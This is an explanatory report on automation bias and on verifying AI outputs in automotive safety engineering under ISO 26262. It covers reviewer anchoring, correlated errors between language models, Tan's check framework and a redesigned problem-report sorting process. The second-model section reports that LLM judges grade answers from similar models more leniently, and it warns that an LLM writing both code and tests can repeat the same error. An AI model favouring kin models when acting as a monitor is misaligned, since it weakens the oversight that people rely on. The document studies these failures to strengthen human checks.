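People who work with automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when an engineer accepts the label "not safety-related" for a report about a soft brake pedal. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an engineer approves an AI-generated hazard list without noticing that unintended braking is missing.

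Anchoring, a related effect, is the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. An engineer who would have rated a hazard C3 unaided may settle on C2 after seeing that the tool rated it C1. The engineer has corrected the tool, but the rating is still too low.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The brake supplier's engineers would face both conditions. Correcting a "not safety-related" label means opening an investigation, while accepting it takes one click. Of the 8,000 labels with a score of at least 0.95, 7,960 are right, so an engineer who checked them all would find a wrong one about every six working days and could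 form a very favourable view of the tool in between.

Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on work that the AI could not do well. The same tool improved their performance on other tasks, so the consultants had apparently not recognised which tasks it did poorly.

The closest evidence to engineering review comes from software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports on a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places, and the developers found more minor issues. They did not find more serious issues, finish sooner or feel more confident. Counting findings alone would therefore have overstated how much the developers' reviews improved.

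One reason may be that reviewers assume the tool has already checked everything. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a survey respondent warned that colleagues might ignore other problems because they think the bot would have mentioned them. This is one person's opinion, but it describes how an error of omission arises. The tool's comments also took up time, and developers closed 26.2 per cent of them without taking action.

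A developer's initial acceptance of AI output is weak evidence that someone has checked it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52 per cent of them. Developers also discard code for reasons other than mistakes, so the figure is not an error rate.

Other experiments found less bias, or bias in the opposite direction. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which reviewers admitted bias against code they believed a machine had written. They called it too complex and hard to understand, although people had written all of it. Such distrust might protect against wrong labels, but it could also lead engineers to dismiss a correct warning.

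*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing work similar to their own, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies of experts doing such work. This is encouraging for firms whose reviewers are safety engineers, but it applies less well to an engineer who confirms 40 labels a day, because repetitive confirmation has little in common with the work they are expert in.

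### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, has tried to turn these effects into a theory of AI-assisted safety analysis. His preprint contains no experiment. He divides a safety engineer's competence into knowledge of the technical domain, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. An LLM is strongest on standards. He calls it a "competence shadow" when a person who starts from the AI's analysis overlooks the same things the AI did.

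He describes four mechanisms and gives each a number, which is the share of the reviewer's ability to find missing hazards that remains.

| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Assumed share left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of the kinds of hazard on the AI's list | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Spends most of the time verifying the list instead of looking for gaps | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some findings because the AI did not have them | 0.7 |
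| Time compression | Gets less time because the AI finished its draft in minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique assumed these numbers, choosing plausible values in line with research on automation bias, and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Each mechanism reduces the ability that remains after the others, so he multiplies the numbers: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10. Under these assumptions, the reviewer keeps about a tenth of the ability to find what the AI missed.

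Suppose a system has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85, and the AI finds 65. With q<sub>h</sub> for the engineer's share, q<sub>AI</sub> for the AI's and s for the product of the four numbers, the expected share that one reviewer and the AI find together is

Q = q<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − q<sub>AI</sub>) × s × q<sub>h</sub>

If the AI's list had no effect on the engineer (s = 1), the engineer would find 85 per cent of the 35 missing hazards, for a total of about 95. If s were 0.10, the engineer would find only three of them, for a total of 68. That is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without the AI.

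The exact result depends on the assumed numbers, but much milder ones lead to the same conclusion. For the pair to do as well as the engineer alone, s has to be at least 0.67. Four losses of only 10 per cent each would leave 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 0.66, which is just too little. A better AI would also help. With Siddique's original numbers, it would need to find 84 per cent of the hazards by itself, almost as many as the engineer. (The paper prints a threshold of 74 per cent, but its own formula gives 84.)

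The model probably underestimates how many gaps an engineer finds in a limited time. It treats an engineer who spends 30 per cent of the time looking for gaps as finding 30 per cent of what a full search would find. The most obvious gaps tend to be found first, so the early hours are more productive than the later ones. In the model, the reviewer also keeps every hazard the AI correctly found and loses no time on false ones, which is too optimistic.

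### Four ways to combine a person and a tool

Siddique compares the usual arrangement, in which the AI drafts and a person reviews, with three others. He calls the results performance bounds, but they are expected values under his assumptions. An engineer working alone finds 85 per cent in each case.

| Arrangement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts, then k people review | q<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − q<sub>AI</sub>) × [1 − (1 − s q<sub>h</sub>)<sup>k</sup>] | 68% (k = 1) |
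| The AI and k people work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − q<sub>h</sub>)<sup>k</sup>(1 − q<sub>AI</sub>) | 88% (k = 3) |
| People do the analysis, and the AI only formats, fills in templates and cross-references | q<sub>h</sub>(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| A person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | q<sub>h</sub> + (1 − q<sub>h</sub>) × a(1 − r)q<sub>AI</sub> | 90% |

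When the AI and the people work separately, ρ and b describe how likely they are to share a blind spot, and Siddique sets them to 0.3 and 0.4. When the AI does only supporting tasks, ε (0.03) is the probability that someone gives it a task that needs engineering judgement, and δ (0.5) is the share of hazards this affects. In the last arrangement, a (0.7) is the share of the AI's new findings that the person accepts, and r (0.3) is how strongly the person's analysis narrows the AI's search.

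The 88 per cent figure for separate work can't be fairly compared with the baseline, because it is for three analysts and the baseline is for one. By the same formula, three analysts would find almost 88 per cent without any AI. With one analyst, the formula gives 84 per cent, which is less than that analyst finds alone. This cannot be right, since merging two lists doesn't remove hazards. The discrepancy arises because the formula includes a deduction for shared blind spots that the baseline omits.

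The result for the person-first arrangement leaves out time pressure, although Siddique says time pressure affects the initial analysis. For separate work, he suggests people under time pressure keep about 85 per cent of their ability. Applying that figure here lowers the result from 90 to 81 per cent, which is below the baseline. A firm that has an engineer do the analysis first, but allows less time for it because an AI will follow, may therefore gain nothing.

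The paper does not establish which of the other three arrangements is best. Its argument against reviewing an AI draft is stronger, because even modest losses support it and it fits the results of the code reviewers, who found more minor issues but no additional serious ones.

### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique concludes from this that firms should qualify workflows and not just tools. Tool qualification assesses whether an output is right and whether somebody would notice if it were wrong. He argues that a plausible but incomplete hazard list is not a malfunction in this sense, even though it makes the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing. He makes the same objection to the annex on AI tools in the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440-1.

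ISO 26262 is less open to this criticism than he suggests. A missing hazard can count as a tool error, as a missing label would for the sorting tool, and tool error detection (TD) already depends on the firm's process. But the classification treats the tool and the check as separate. An engineer who estimates TD asks how well reviewers find errors, and has no particular reason to ask whether the tool makes them worse at it. The estimate may then be based on how well they performed before the firm introduced the tool.

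Siddique proposes that assessors ask which arrangement produced each analysis, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and how much of the content is AI output with only light editing. Assessors cannot tell from the finished document how it was produced, because two FMEA tables may look the same even if an engineer thought through one and only approved the other. The firm therefore has to record how it did the work.

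*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI-assisted analysis itself, treating the LLM, the automatic validation and the engineer on duty as parts of one system. This revealed hazards that an analysis of the product would not, such as unlogged AI requests, instructions that changed between runs and reports issued with unresolved validation errors. The brake supplier could analyse its sorting process the same way and ask, for example, what happens if an engineer sees a label before the attached photo has loaded.

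The quality of human review can also change over time. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* that engineers who constantly use generated content may lose domain knowledge and critical thinking. Siddique suspects that reviewers are most affected at first, then learn to compensate, and may later become complacent. Neither claim is backed by measurements. If they are right, testing reviewers only once, shortly after training, would not show how well they perform later.

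### What AI assistance adds

Some AI tools are more accurate than most of the people who would check them. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared two models with seven experts on a preliminary analysis of security risks. The experts' accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. A model with additional training on such analyses was 90 per cent accurate, better than six of the seven experts, while a general-purpose model was 52.5 per cent accurate. The test was small and concerned security rather than safety, but it suggests that results from general-purpose models may underestimate what a specialised tool could do.

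An AI tool can also cover more possible hazards than a team has time to examine. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), an analysis of systems with machine learning components quickly became unmanageable as it grew to dozens of stakeholders, hundreds of possible losses and thousands of hazards. The paper also warns that developers without safety training may use AI support to do a more superficial analysis. A long list of hazards is useful only if someone has the time and knowledge to work out which ones matter.

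An AI tool's value depends mostly on whether it finds hazards the engineer would miss. A tool that finds 65 per cent of all hazards adds nothing if the engineer would have found the same ones, while a weaker tool is worth having if it finds a few that the engineer would have missed. This favours using the AI after the engineer has started the analysis. Siddique cites one such tool, Shentu and Trapp's fault tree assistant, which suggests further causes for trees that engineers have started.

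Some experimental evidence supports this order. Siddique cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, significantly reduced over-reliance. One form of it has people decide for themselves first. But the advantage of going first in a hazard analysis is so far a prediction from Siddique's model. He calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers perform the same task under each arrangement. Until these are done, a firm would have to test the effect on its own staff.

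The main objection to having engineers complete the analysis before seeing the AI's version is that it loses most of the time firms save by having the AI draft first. The AI still improves the result, which may well justify the extra time for an ASIL D hazard analysis, because a team carries it out once and then builds on it for years.

Having engineers read every report without seeing the tool's label is harder to justify for 10,000 problem reports a year. Suppose the brake supplier's engineers do this and miss 50 of the 500 safety-related reports. The software then shows them the reports where they and the tool disagree. If the tool labelled half of the 50 correctly, and the engineers accept every correction, the number missed falls to 25. That is fewer than the 40 missed under threshold routing, but the engineers have to read all 10,000 reports.

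## What independent verification has to consist of

An engineer who labels problem reports without seeing the AI tool's answers provides an independent check. Approving the tool's answers one by one may not be an independent check, even if the reviewer works in another department. ISO 26262 specifies how organisationally independent some reviewers must be from the author, but a reviewer who meets those rules can still make the same mistake as the tool.

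### Three activities with different rules

Engineers may call all of the following "verification", but ISO 26262 has separate rules for each.

| | Verification | Confirmation measures | Checks for tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this work product meet its requirements? | Did the firm follow the standard, and is the system functionally safe? | Would anyone notice if this tool were wrong? |
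| Rules | Part 8, clause 9 | Part 2, clause 6 | Part 8, clause 11 |
| Who or what does it | A person or program that the firm chooses | Someone with the required independence | A person, a program or a restriction in the process |
| Effect of the ASIL | Applies from ASIL A to D | More independence at higher ASILs | None on the TD rating |

Verification compares a work product with its requirements, for example a brake software design with the safety requirements it must implement. ISO groups the rules in clause 9 under planning, specification, and execution and evaluation, and none of these headings concerns who does the work. A Siemens blog post about chip design calls the clause "bookkeeping" and points to another part of the standard for methods such as simulation. The clause therefore seems to leave much of the choice to the firm. If a supplier wants someone other than the engineer who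 prompted the LLM to check an AI-drafted requirement, it should write that into its verification plan.

Confirmation measures concern compliance with the standard and the safety of the whole system. ISO (2018) divides them into confirmation reviews, functional safety audits and functional safety assessments. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article from a Chinese engineering site, explains the differences. A confirmation review examines an important work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, for correctness, completeness and consistency with the standard. An audit examines whether the firm followed its planned processes. An assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, and can build on the results of reviews and audits.

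Four levels describe how independent the person must be from those who created the work product.

| Level | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is advisable, and if the firm carries it out, a different person must do so |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | A person from a different team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | A person from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

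These definitions also come from 42how, whose English text is a ChatGPT translation. In the definitions, a confirmation measure appears as a "recognized measure", which a newcomer could mistake for another kind of measure.

A table in Part 2 sets the level of independence required for each measure and ASIL, and this level increases with the ASIL. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, compliance at the higher ASILs also requires a functional safety assessment. The brake supplier has hazards up to ASIL D, so it must meet the strictest requirements.

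The 2018 edition does not seem to require a separate confirmation review of tool qualification. The requirements in clause 11 end with validation of the tool, and no heading mentions such a review. ZVEI's list of confirmation reviews relevant to software doesn't include one either, only reviews of the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case. A supplier should check the table in Part 2 before relying on this.

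An assessor could still examine tool qualification without a separate review. 42how explains that an assessment covers the work products that the safety plan requires. If these include the tool's evaluation and qualification reports, the assessor can reject a poor argument for high confidence in error detection (TD1).

However, an assessor will not usually find individual tool errors. One from another company could examine the brake supplier's procedure for problem reports and find every required document in place while 40 safety-related reports sit in the quality queue. To find them, a person or tool has to check the reports' labels.

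### Shared causes of error

A second wheel-speed sensor is little help if one blown fuse cuts power to both. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) therefore covers the analysis of dependent failures, which are failures that are not statistically independent, often because they share a cause. The standard applies this analysis to the product, but a firm can also ask what could make a tool and the check on it wrong at the same time.

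One shared cause of error is a person who both sets up the tool and checks its output. If the engineer who wrote the sorting tool's prompt wrongly believes that only a loss of braking force is safety-related, the prompt will contain that mistake, and the engineer will repeat it when reviewing the labels. Level I1 requires a different reviewer because that person may not share the belief.

Incomplete input can mislead a reviewer from any department. If a web form has cut off the sentence about a sinking brake pedal, even an external specialist with I3 independence would approve the wrong label. To catch this error, the reviewer needs the original message or a count of reports that end mid-sentence.

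A human reviewer and a tool can also share a method. If the tool relies heavily on words such as "brake" and "pedal", and the reviewer searches the quality queue for the same words, both will miss a driver's report that the car "kept rolling towards the garage door".

Shared software is easy to overlook because it isn't apparent from product names. Two sorting tools from different vendors may send their text to the same hosted LLM, in which case neither provides an independent check on the other. The supplier needs to ask each vendor which model its product uses, and ask again after updates.

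For any check that follows the sorting tool, the number of escapes that remain is

escapes left = escapes × share of those escapes that the check also misses

The share in this formula is the check's miss rate on the 40, not its overall miss rate. A check may find 95 per cent of all safety-related reports and still miss most of the 40 if it does poorly on the same vague descriptions as the tool.

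### A person who works without seeing the answer

Hiding the tool's label, score and explanation from the engineer removes the most direct source of automation bias. The engineer can still infer the label if all the reports come from the quality queue, so the supplier should mix in reports from the other queue.

Tan treats this kind of independent first judgement as supporting evidence, but not proof, that the AI did not influence the reviewer. Even without any influence, a person and a tool may find the same reports difficult. Suppose engineers working this way miss 10 per cent of all safety-related reports, but 25 per cent of the 40 that the tool missed, because those are the most oddly worded. The tool and the engineers would then both miss ten reports, rather than the four expected from the overall rate.

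### A second AI model

Reading every report takes engineers a lot of time, so a firm may prefer to have a second AI model check the first. Suppose the brake supplier runs a second model on the 8,000 reports that passed, and an engineer reads any that it labels "safety-related". The second model misses 8 per cent when tested on all safety-related reports, the same as the tool.

If the verification step's misses are independent of the tool's, it overlooks 8 per cent of the 40 errors the tool missed, which leaves about three. If it repeats half of the tool's misses, 20 remain.

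| Of the 500 safety-related reports | Independent misses | Half of the tool's misses repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 423 | 440 |
| Only the tool misses | 37 | 20 |
| Only the second model misses | 37 | 20 |
| Both miss | 3 | 20 |
| Second model's miss rate | 8% | 8% |
| Same outcome from both | 85% | 92% |

A separate test of the second model would give 8 per cent in either case. To tell the cases apart, the supplier has to run the second model on reports that it knows the tool missed, and its 2,000 labelled reports contain only eight of these. Even if the second model caught all eight, it could miss up to 31 per cent of such reports, at 95 per cent confidence, which would leave 12 of the 40 escapes.

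Research on other tasks suggests that different models' errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

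On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two HELM models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

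The supplier needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the tool is wrong. The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers are always the same. The results show that mistakes tend to have common causes, but they don't measure that rate for brake reports.

Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Average pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

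Their third test was closer to sorting problem reports. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own on a sample of 450 CV-job pairs. For a typical pair of models, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, which were subjective. If a person rated a CV too low, two accurate models would both appear to rate it too high.

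*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, much as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. The researchers calculate the observed agreement from the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

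The calculation is simple if only the final labels are available and there are two possible labels. When the second model repeats half of the tool's misses, the expected agreement is 0.92<sup>2</sup> + 0.08<sup>2</sup> = 0.853 and the observed agreement is 0.92, which gives (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46. Compared with independent models, agreement is only seven points higher, yet six times as many escapes remain.

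Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

They also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model, for instance, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent correct against 41). A second model at the brake supplier should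 therefore label the reports itself, rather than judge whether the tool's labels look right.

Both papers use models that are well behind current ones, and neither tests safety work. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which may matter more than how similar their remaining mistakes are. But overall accuracy is a poor way to choose the second model. Suppose one candidate misses 4 per cent of all safety-related reports but 12 of the tool's 40 escapes, while another misses 15 per cent overall but only eight of the 40. The second candidate is the better check here, provided it doesn't give engineers too many false alarms.

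Giving the second model different input may help more than using a model from another vendor. For example, it could receive the fault codes stored in the car instead of the driver's description. Even if the driver described a soft brake pedal badly, the car might have stored a pressure warning.

### Tests on the target

A test on the target runs the software on the control unit that will go into the car, or on equivalent hardware, and measures what the software does. This method shares little with the way an LLM writes code. If the generated code is too slow, the brake pressure will arrive late in the test, even if the code looked convincing to a reviewer.

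The expected result is the weak point of a test, because someone has to derive it from the requirement. Suppose a requirement specifies that pressure must build up "within 150 ms of the driver's request", and the LLM writing the code interprets this as 150 ms after the controller has processed the request. If the same LLM also writes the test, the test will start timing at the same wrong moment, and a brake that responds too late will pass. An engineer who has not seen the code should derive the expected values separately.

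Target tests can't check the labels on problem reports, because an engineer can try to reproduce a soft brake pedal on a test car only after somebody has decided that the report is worth investigating.

### Sound checks and faithful specifications

A deterministic checker is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same input, whether a person or an LLM produced it. Its approval means that the work meets the requirement only if two conditions hold, which Tan distinguishes.

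The checker must be sound, which means that it accepts only work that satisfies the written specification:

checker accepts → specification holds

A sound checker may reject good work, which takes extra time but does not let an error through. Engineers can sometimes prove soundness mathematically. Otherwise they have to support it with tests and reviews of the checker.

The specification must also be faithful, meaning it captures what the requirement was meant to achieve. Suppose the brake is required to hold a stationary car on a slope after the driver releases the pedal. The engineers turn this into a machine-checkable rule that the pressure must stay at or above 40 bar while the wheel speed is zero and the pedal is released. An LLM writes the code, and the checker proves that the code obeys the rule in every case. On a steep ramp with a loaded trailer, 40 bar is not enough and the car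 rolls backwards, even though the proof is correct.

Mathematical proof generally cannot show that the specification matches the requirement, because the requirement is in ordinary language. Engineers can trace each clause of the requirement to the specification, try examples, or have a colleague write a second specification from the requirement and compare the two. A responsible person then approves the result. Tan stresses that this approval records a decision and does not prove that the specification is right. The problem may not arise if the requirement is already formal, such as a data format that a program can check directly.

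Independence matters in different ways for the two conditions. If the engineers have proved that the checker is sound, it makes no difference who wrote it. If they rely on tests and reviews, a separately developed checker is more convincing because it is less likely to share the generator's mistakes. Even with a perfect checker, it is valuable for a person to interpret the requirement separately, because an LLM that drafts both the code and the specification can make the same error in both, and the code will still match the specification.

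A good checker can also make the human review worse. If the firm tells the reviewer to examine only what the checker does not cover, it needs to know exactly where the checker's coverage ends. In the slope example, the reviewer might skip brake pressure because "the checker handles pressure", and nobody would ask whether 40 bar is enough. Tan calls this review narrowing.

### Tan's framework

Tan assigns a check to each step of an engineering workflow because no single check suits every task. The framework, described in an October 2026 preprint, has five types of arrangement, one with two variants.

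| Type | What the AI does | What has to happen before the firm uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the result | A deterministic checker accepts it against an approved specification |
| B | Produces the result | A statistically calibrated threshold accepts it |
| C, adjudicate | Produces a draft | An authorised person accepts it, possibly after changes |
| C, assist | Gives advice | An authorised person produces the result |
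| D | Nothing | An established deterministic tool produces the result |
| E | Nothing | People produce the result without AI |

The types of check provide different guarantees and are not ranked. A type A check guarantees that an individual result meets a specification, while a type B check limits the error rate across many cases. A type C check guarantees only that a named person with the authority to decide did so, not that the decision was right.

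To choose a type for a step, engineers first ask whether an established tool already does the work and AI would add nothing useful. If so, the step is type D. If AI cannot contribute or the firm does not permit it to, the step is type E. If AI may contribute but its output may not become the final result, the step is type C, with AI as an assistant. For the remaining steps, engineers choose type A if they already have a suitable checker, not just a plan to build one. Without a checker, they choose type B if they have a calibrated threshold, and otherwise type C, with a person who accepts or rejects each draft.

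For each step, the firm also records the requirement, any specification, the evidence and what happens if the AI's output fails the check. It may use AI in that step only once the evidence is complete.

The brake supplier's sorting tool would fall under type C. No program can check whether a report describes a hazard, and the supplier has not shown that its 0.95 threshold keeps the miss rate acceptably low. An authorised person would therefore have to accept every label, so the supplier could not send 8,000 reports to the quality queue unread.

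### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, the beam that runs along the wing. The workflow had 17 steps. One was type A and six were type D. In four, a person accepted or rejected AI drafts, and in six, AI gave advice. None was type B or E.

In the type A step, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry. Claude worked from a fixed prompt and could not see the checker, a reference program or any later results. Tan had first tested the checker on 32 cases, including versions of the reference program with deliberate errors that the checker had to reject. If Claude's program had failed three times, an engineer would have written a replacement and put it through the same checker.

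Claude's first program passed all 23 checks. One success doesn't show how often the model gets such a program right. The checks also covered only stated geometric properties, so Tan separately judged whether the geometry suited the analysis.

Conventional software then calculated the stresses. It divides the part into a mesh of small elements, and engineers repeat the calculation with smaller elements to see whether the result converges. Tan had decided beforehand to accept a stress value only if it changed by no more than 5 per cent between the medium and the fine mesh.

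In the flange, the relevant stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9 per cent of the final value. Although the higher figure was only 53 per cent of the permitted 469 megapascals, the software reported that the stress had not converged, and Tan left the stress criteria open for engineering judgement. The buckling results passed because they met both their limit and their convergence rule.

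The flange result also exposed a mistake in the approved specification. Tan had excluded the region where the spar was clamped, expecting an unreliable stress peak there, but another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load was applied. A later calculation that excluded both ends changed by only about 0.2 per cent, which suggests that the problem was local. Tan did not use this calculation to pass the result. Changing a rule after seeing the result would have made it much easier to explain away a real problem.

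The case shows that someone can carry out the framework from start to finish, but it is weak evidence that the framework improves safety. It is one case, from aircraft structures rather than cars, with no comparison against the same work done without the framework. Tan designed the study, approved the criteria and made all the judgements that the framework assigns to a person. Nobody else reviewed those judgements independently, so under ISO 26262 they would not meet even level I1 for a work product that Tan had created.

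## A sorting process redesigned to meet the standard

Under threshold routing, the brake supplier relies on the AI tool's own score to decide which reports no safety engineer will read. The supplier could stop relying on that score and still leave some reports unread, as long as its reason for skipping them does not come from the tool. The redesign below is an invented example. No standards body has approved it as a template, and a real supplier would have to justify its own version in its safety case.

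### Step one: a fixed rule replaces the score

A report may skip safety review only if it concerns elements that carry no safety requirement and the supplier has shown that these elements cannot interfere with elements that do. "Element" is the standard's word for a part of the system, such as a software module or a circuit. An ordinary program, the rule engine, looks up the component named in the report and applies this rule. If the component field is empty or contains an unknown name, the report goes to a safety engineer.

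Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 reports qualify, many of them about menu texts or comfort settings. A report of a soft pedal does not qualify, even if the tool rates it harmless with high confidence, because the pedal sensor carries safety requirements. A report that "the car felt odd in the rain" does not qualify either, because it names no component.

The rule's second condition is necessary because a module with no safety task can still interfere with one that has a safety task. QNX (2013), which sells operating systems for embedded devices, gives the example of a component that starts a heavy calculation just as the system enters a failure condition. If the calculation takes up all the processor's time, an alarm process may not run.

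ISO 26262 calls the absence of such effects freedom from interference. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the first edition, which defines it as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) describes three kinds of interference and the usual protections, shown here with brake examples.

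| Interference | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A menu module overwrites a stored brake pressure | A memory protection unit, which blocks writes into another module's memory |
| Timing and execution | A menu module occupies the processor and delays the brake control | A watchdog, which detects late or missing tasks |
| Communication | A message with the wheel speed arrives corrupted | A checksum and a counter that the receiver checks |

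Haworth doubted that the definition captures what its writers intended, because an element could flood another with messages while still doing its own job, and so might not count as having failed. Drew replied that anyone who used this as a reason not to fix the problem had "bigger problems than the precise wording of the standard". The supplier can avoid the argument by writing its rule to cover any disturbance, whether or not the disturbing element has failed.

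The number of reports the rule can clear depends on the controller's design. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), all software on a control unit must meet the highest ASIL present unless separate partitions ensure freedom from interference. Some firms choose to develop everything to the highest ASIL instead of using partitions. ZVEI explains that the non-safety modules then receive their own safety requirement not to disturb the others. In such a controller, the rule would clear no reports about the software.

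### The records behind the rule

The rule engine needs a traceability table that links every component name on the report form to the elements it refers to, and each element to its safety requirements. If an element has no safety requirements, the table must cite the analysis showing freedom from interference.

This analysis is part of the work on dependent failures in Part 9 of the standard, which also contains the criteria for letting elements with different ASILs coexist (ISO, 2018). Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* describes the analysis as resource-intensive, because engineers have to examine every part that could affect a safety-related one. A supplier that mixes ASILs in one controller has to do this analysis for the product anyway, so the sorting rule mainly adds the work of keeping the table current.

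ZVEI warns that changes to the software architecture can invalidate the assumptions and conclusions of a safety analysis. The supplier therefore needs a separate table for each software release. The rule engine has to use the table for the release in the reported vehicle, because a driver may complain in 2027 about software from 2025.

### Step two: the score can only add review

The AI tool still labels and scores every report, but it cannot remove any from review. The supplier uses its output only to move reports up the engineers' queue or to pull reports that the rule has cleared back into review.

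Suppose the tool pulls back every cleared report that it labels "safety-related" or scores below 0.95. In the original process, it sent about 16 per cent of the harmless reports (1,540 of 9,500) to an engineer. At the same rate, it would pull back about 800 of the 5,000 cleared reports, adding 80 hours of reading. A badly chosen threshold now wastes engineers' time, but it cannot send a report about a brake fault to the quality queue.

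The supplier can then argue that none of its safety activities relies on the tool, so clause 11 does not require it to qualify the tool. It can no longer argue this if it counts the pulled-back reports in its safety case as protection against mistakes in the rule. The supplier should also watch for a malfunction that adds many harmless reports to the queue, because reviewers miss more when they are tired.

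Even changing the order in which engineers read reports can remove some from review. If engineers fall behind and have not read the reports at the bottom when the next software release goes out, the score has in effect excluded those reports. Every report therefore needs a review deadline that does not depend on its score.

Other AI functions can remove information in less obvious ways. *Learning Software Bug Reports* (2025), a review of machine learning research, lists detecting duplicate reports among the common tasks. Grouping similar reports helps an engineer see that 60 drivers have described the same fault. But if the software closes a new report as a duplicate of one already dismissed, nobody will read the new report, which might contain the decisive detail. The review also found that the number of studies on summarising reports rose from one in 2014–2019 to nine in 2020–2023. A summary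 saves reading time but may leave out the sentence about the brake pedal, so the engineer has to judge the original text.

### Step three: the engineer decides first

The engineer reads the original message and attachments, chooses a label and writes down a reason before the software shows the tool's label and score. This order is based on the evidence on automation bias, although nobody has yet tested it on safety engineers sorting reports.

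If the queue were sorted by score, the engineer would soon learn that the tool had rated the reports at the top as suspicious. The supplier can instead use the score to choose each day's batch of about 23 reports, including those pulled back, and then shuffle the batch.

Disagreements between the engineer and the tool also need a one-way rule. An engineer who marked a report harmless may change the label to safety-related after seeing the tool's answer. If the engineer marked it safety-related, they may not withdraw that label because of the tool, and a second engineer who has seen neither answer must decide.

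In Tan's framework, this changes the AI's role from drafting a label to giving advice. The framework requires a record of who decided, on what authority and evidence, and what the AI contributed. The supplier still has to measure how often the person who decides is right.

### Step four: logs, versions and escapes

For each report, the supplier logs the original message, the component field, the rule's result, the tool's label and score, and the engineer's first and final judgements. It also logs the versions of the rule, the traceability table, the model and the prompt, and keeps all four fixed until someone approves a change. Certain events require a new evaluation.

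| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New software release or changed architecture | Update and approve the table before the rule clears any report on that release |
| New safety requirement | Run the rule again on earlier reports and review those that no longer qualify |
| New model, prompt or way of calculating the score | Repeat the labelled tests and check how many reports the tool pulls back |
| New report form or new group of reporters | Sample reports to see how often the component field is right |
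| The person authorised to approve the table leaves | Stop clearing reports until a successor has that authority |

According to Tan, a lapsed authorisation or an unmonitored change in the population of cases is enough to suspend the AI's use, and the step then returns to its existing process. The supplier can apply the same principle to the rule by sending the affected reports to a safety engineer while a response is outstanding.

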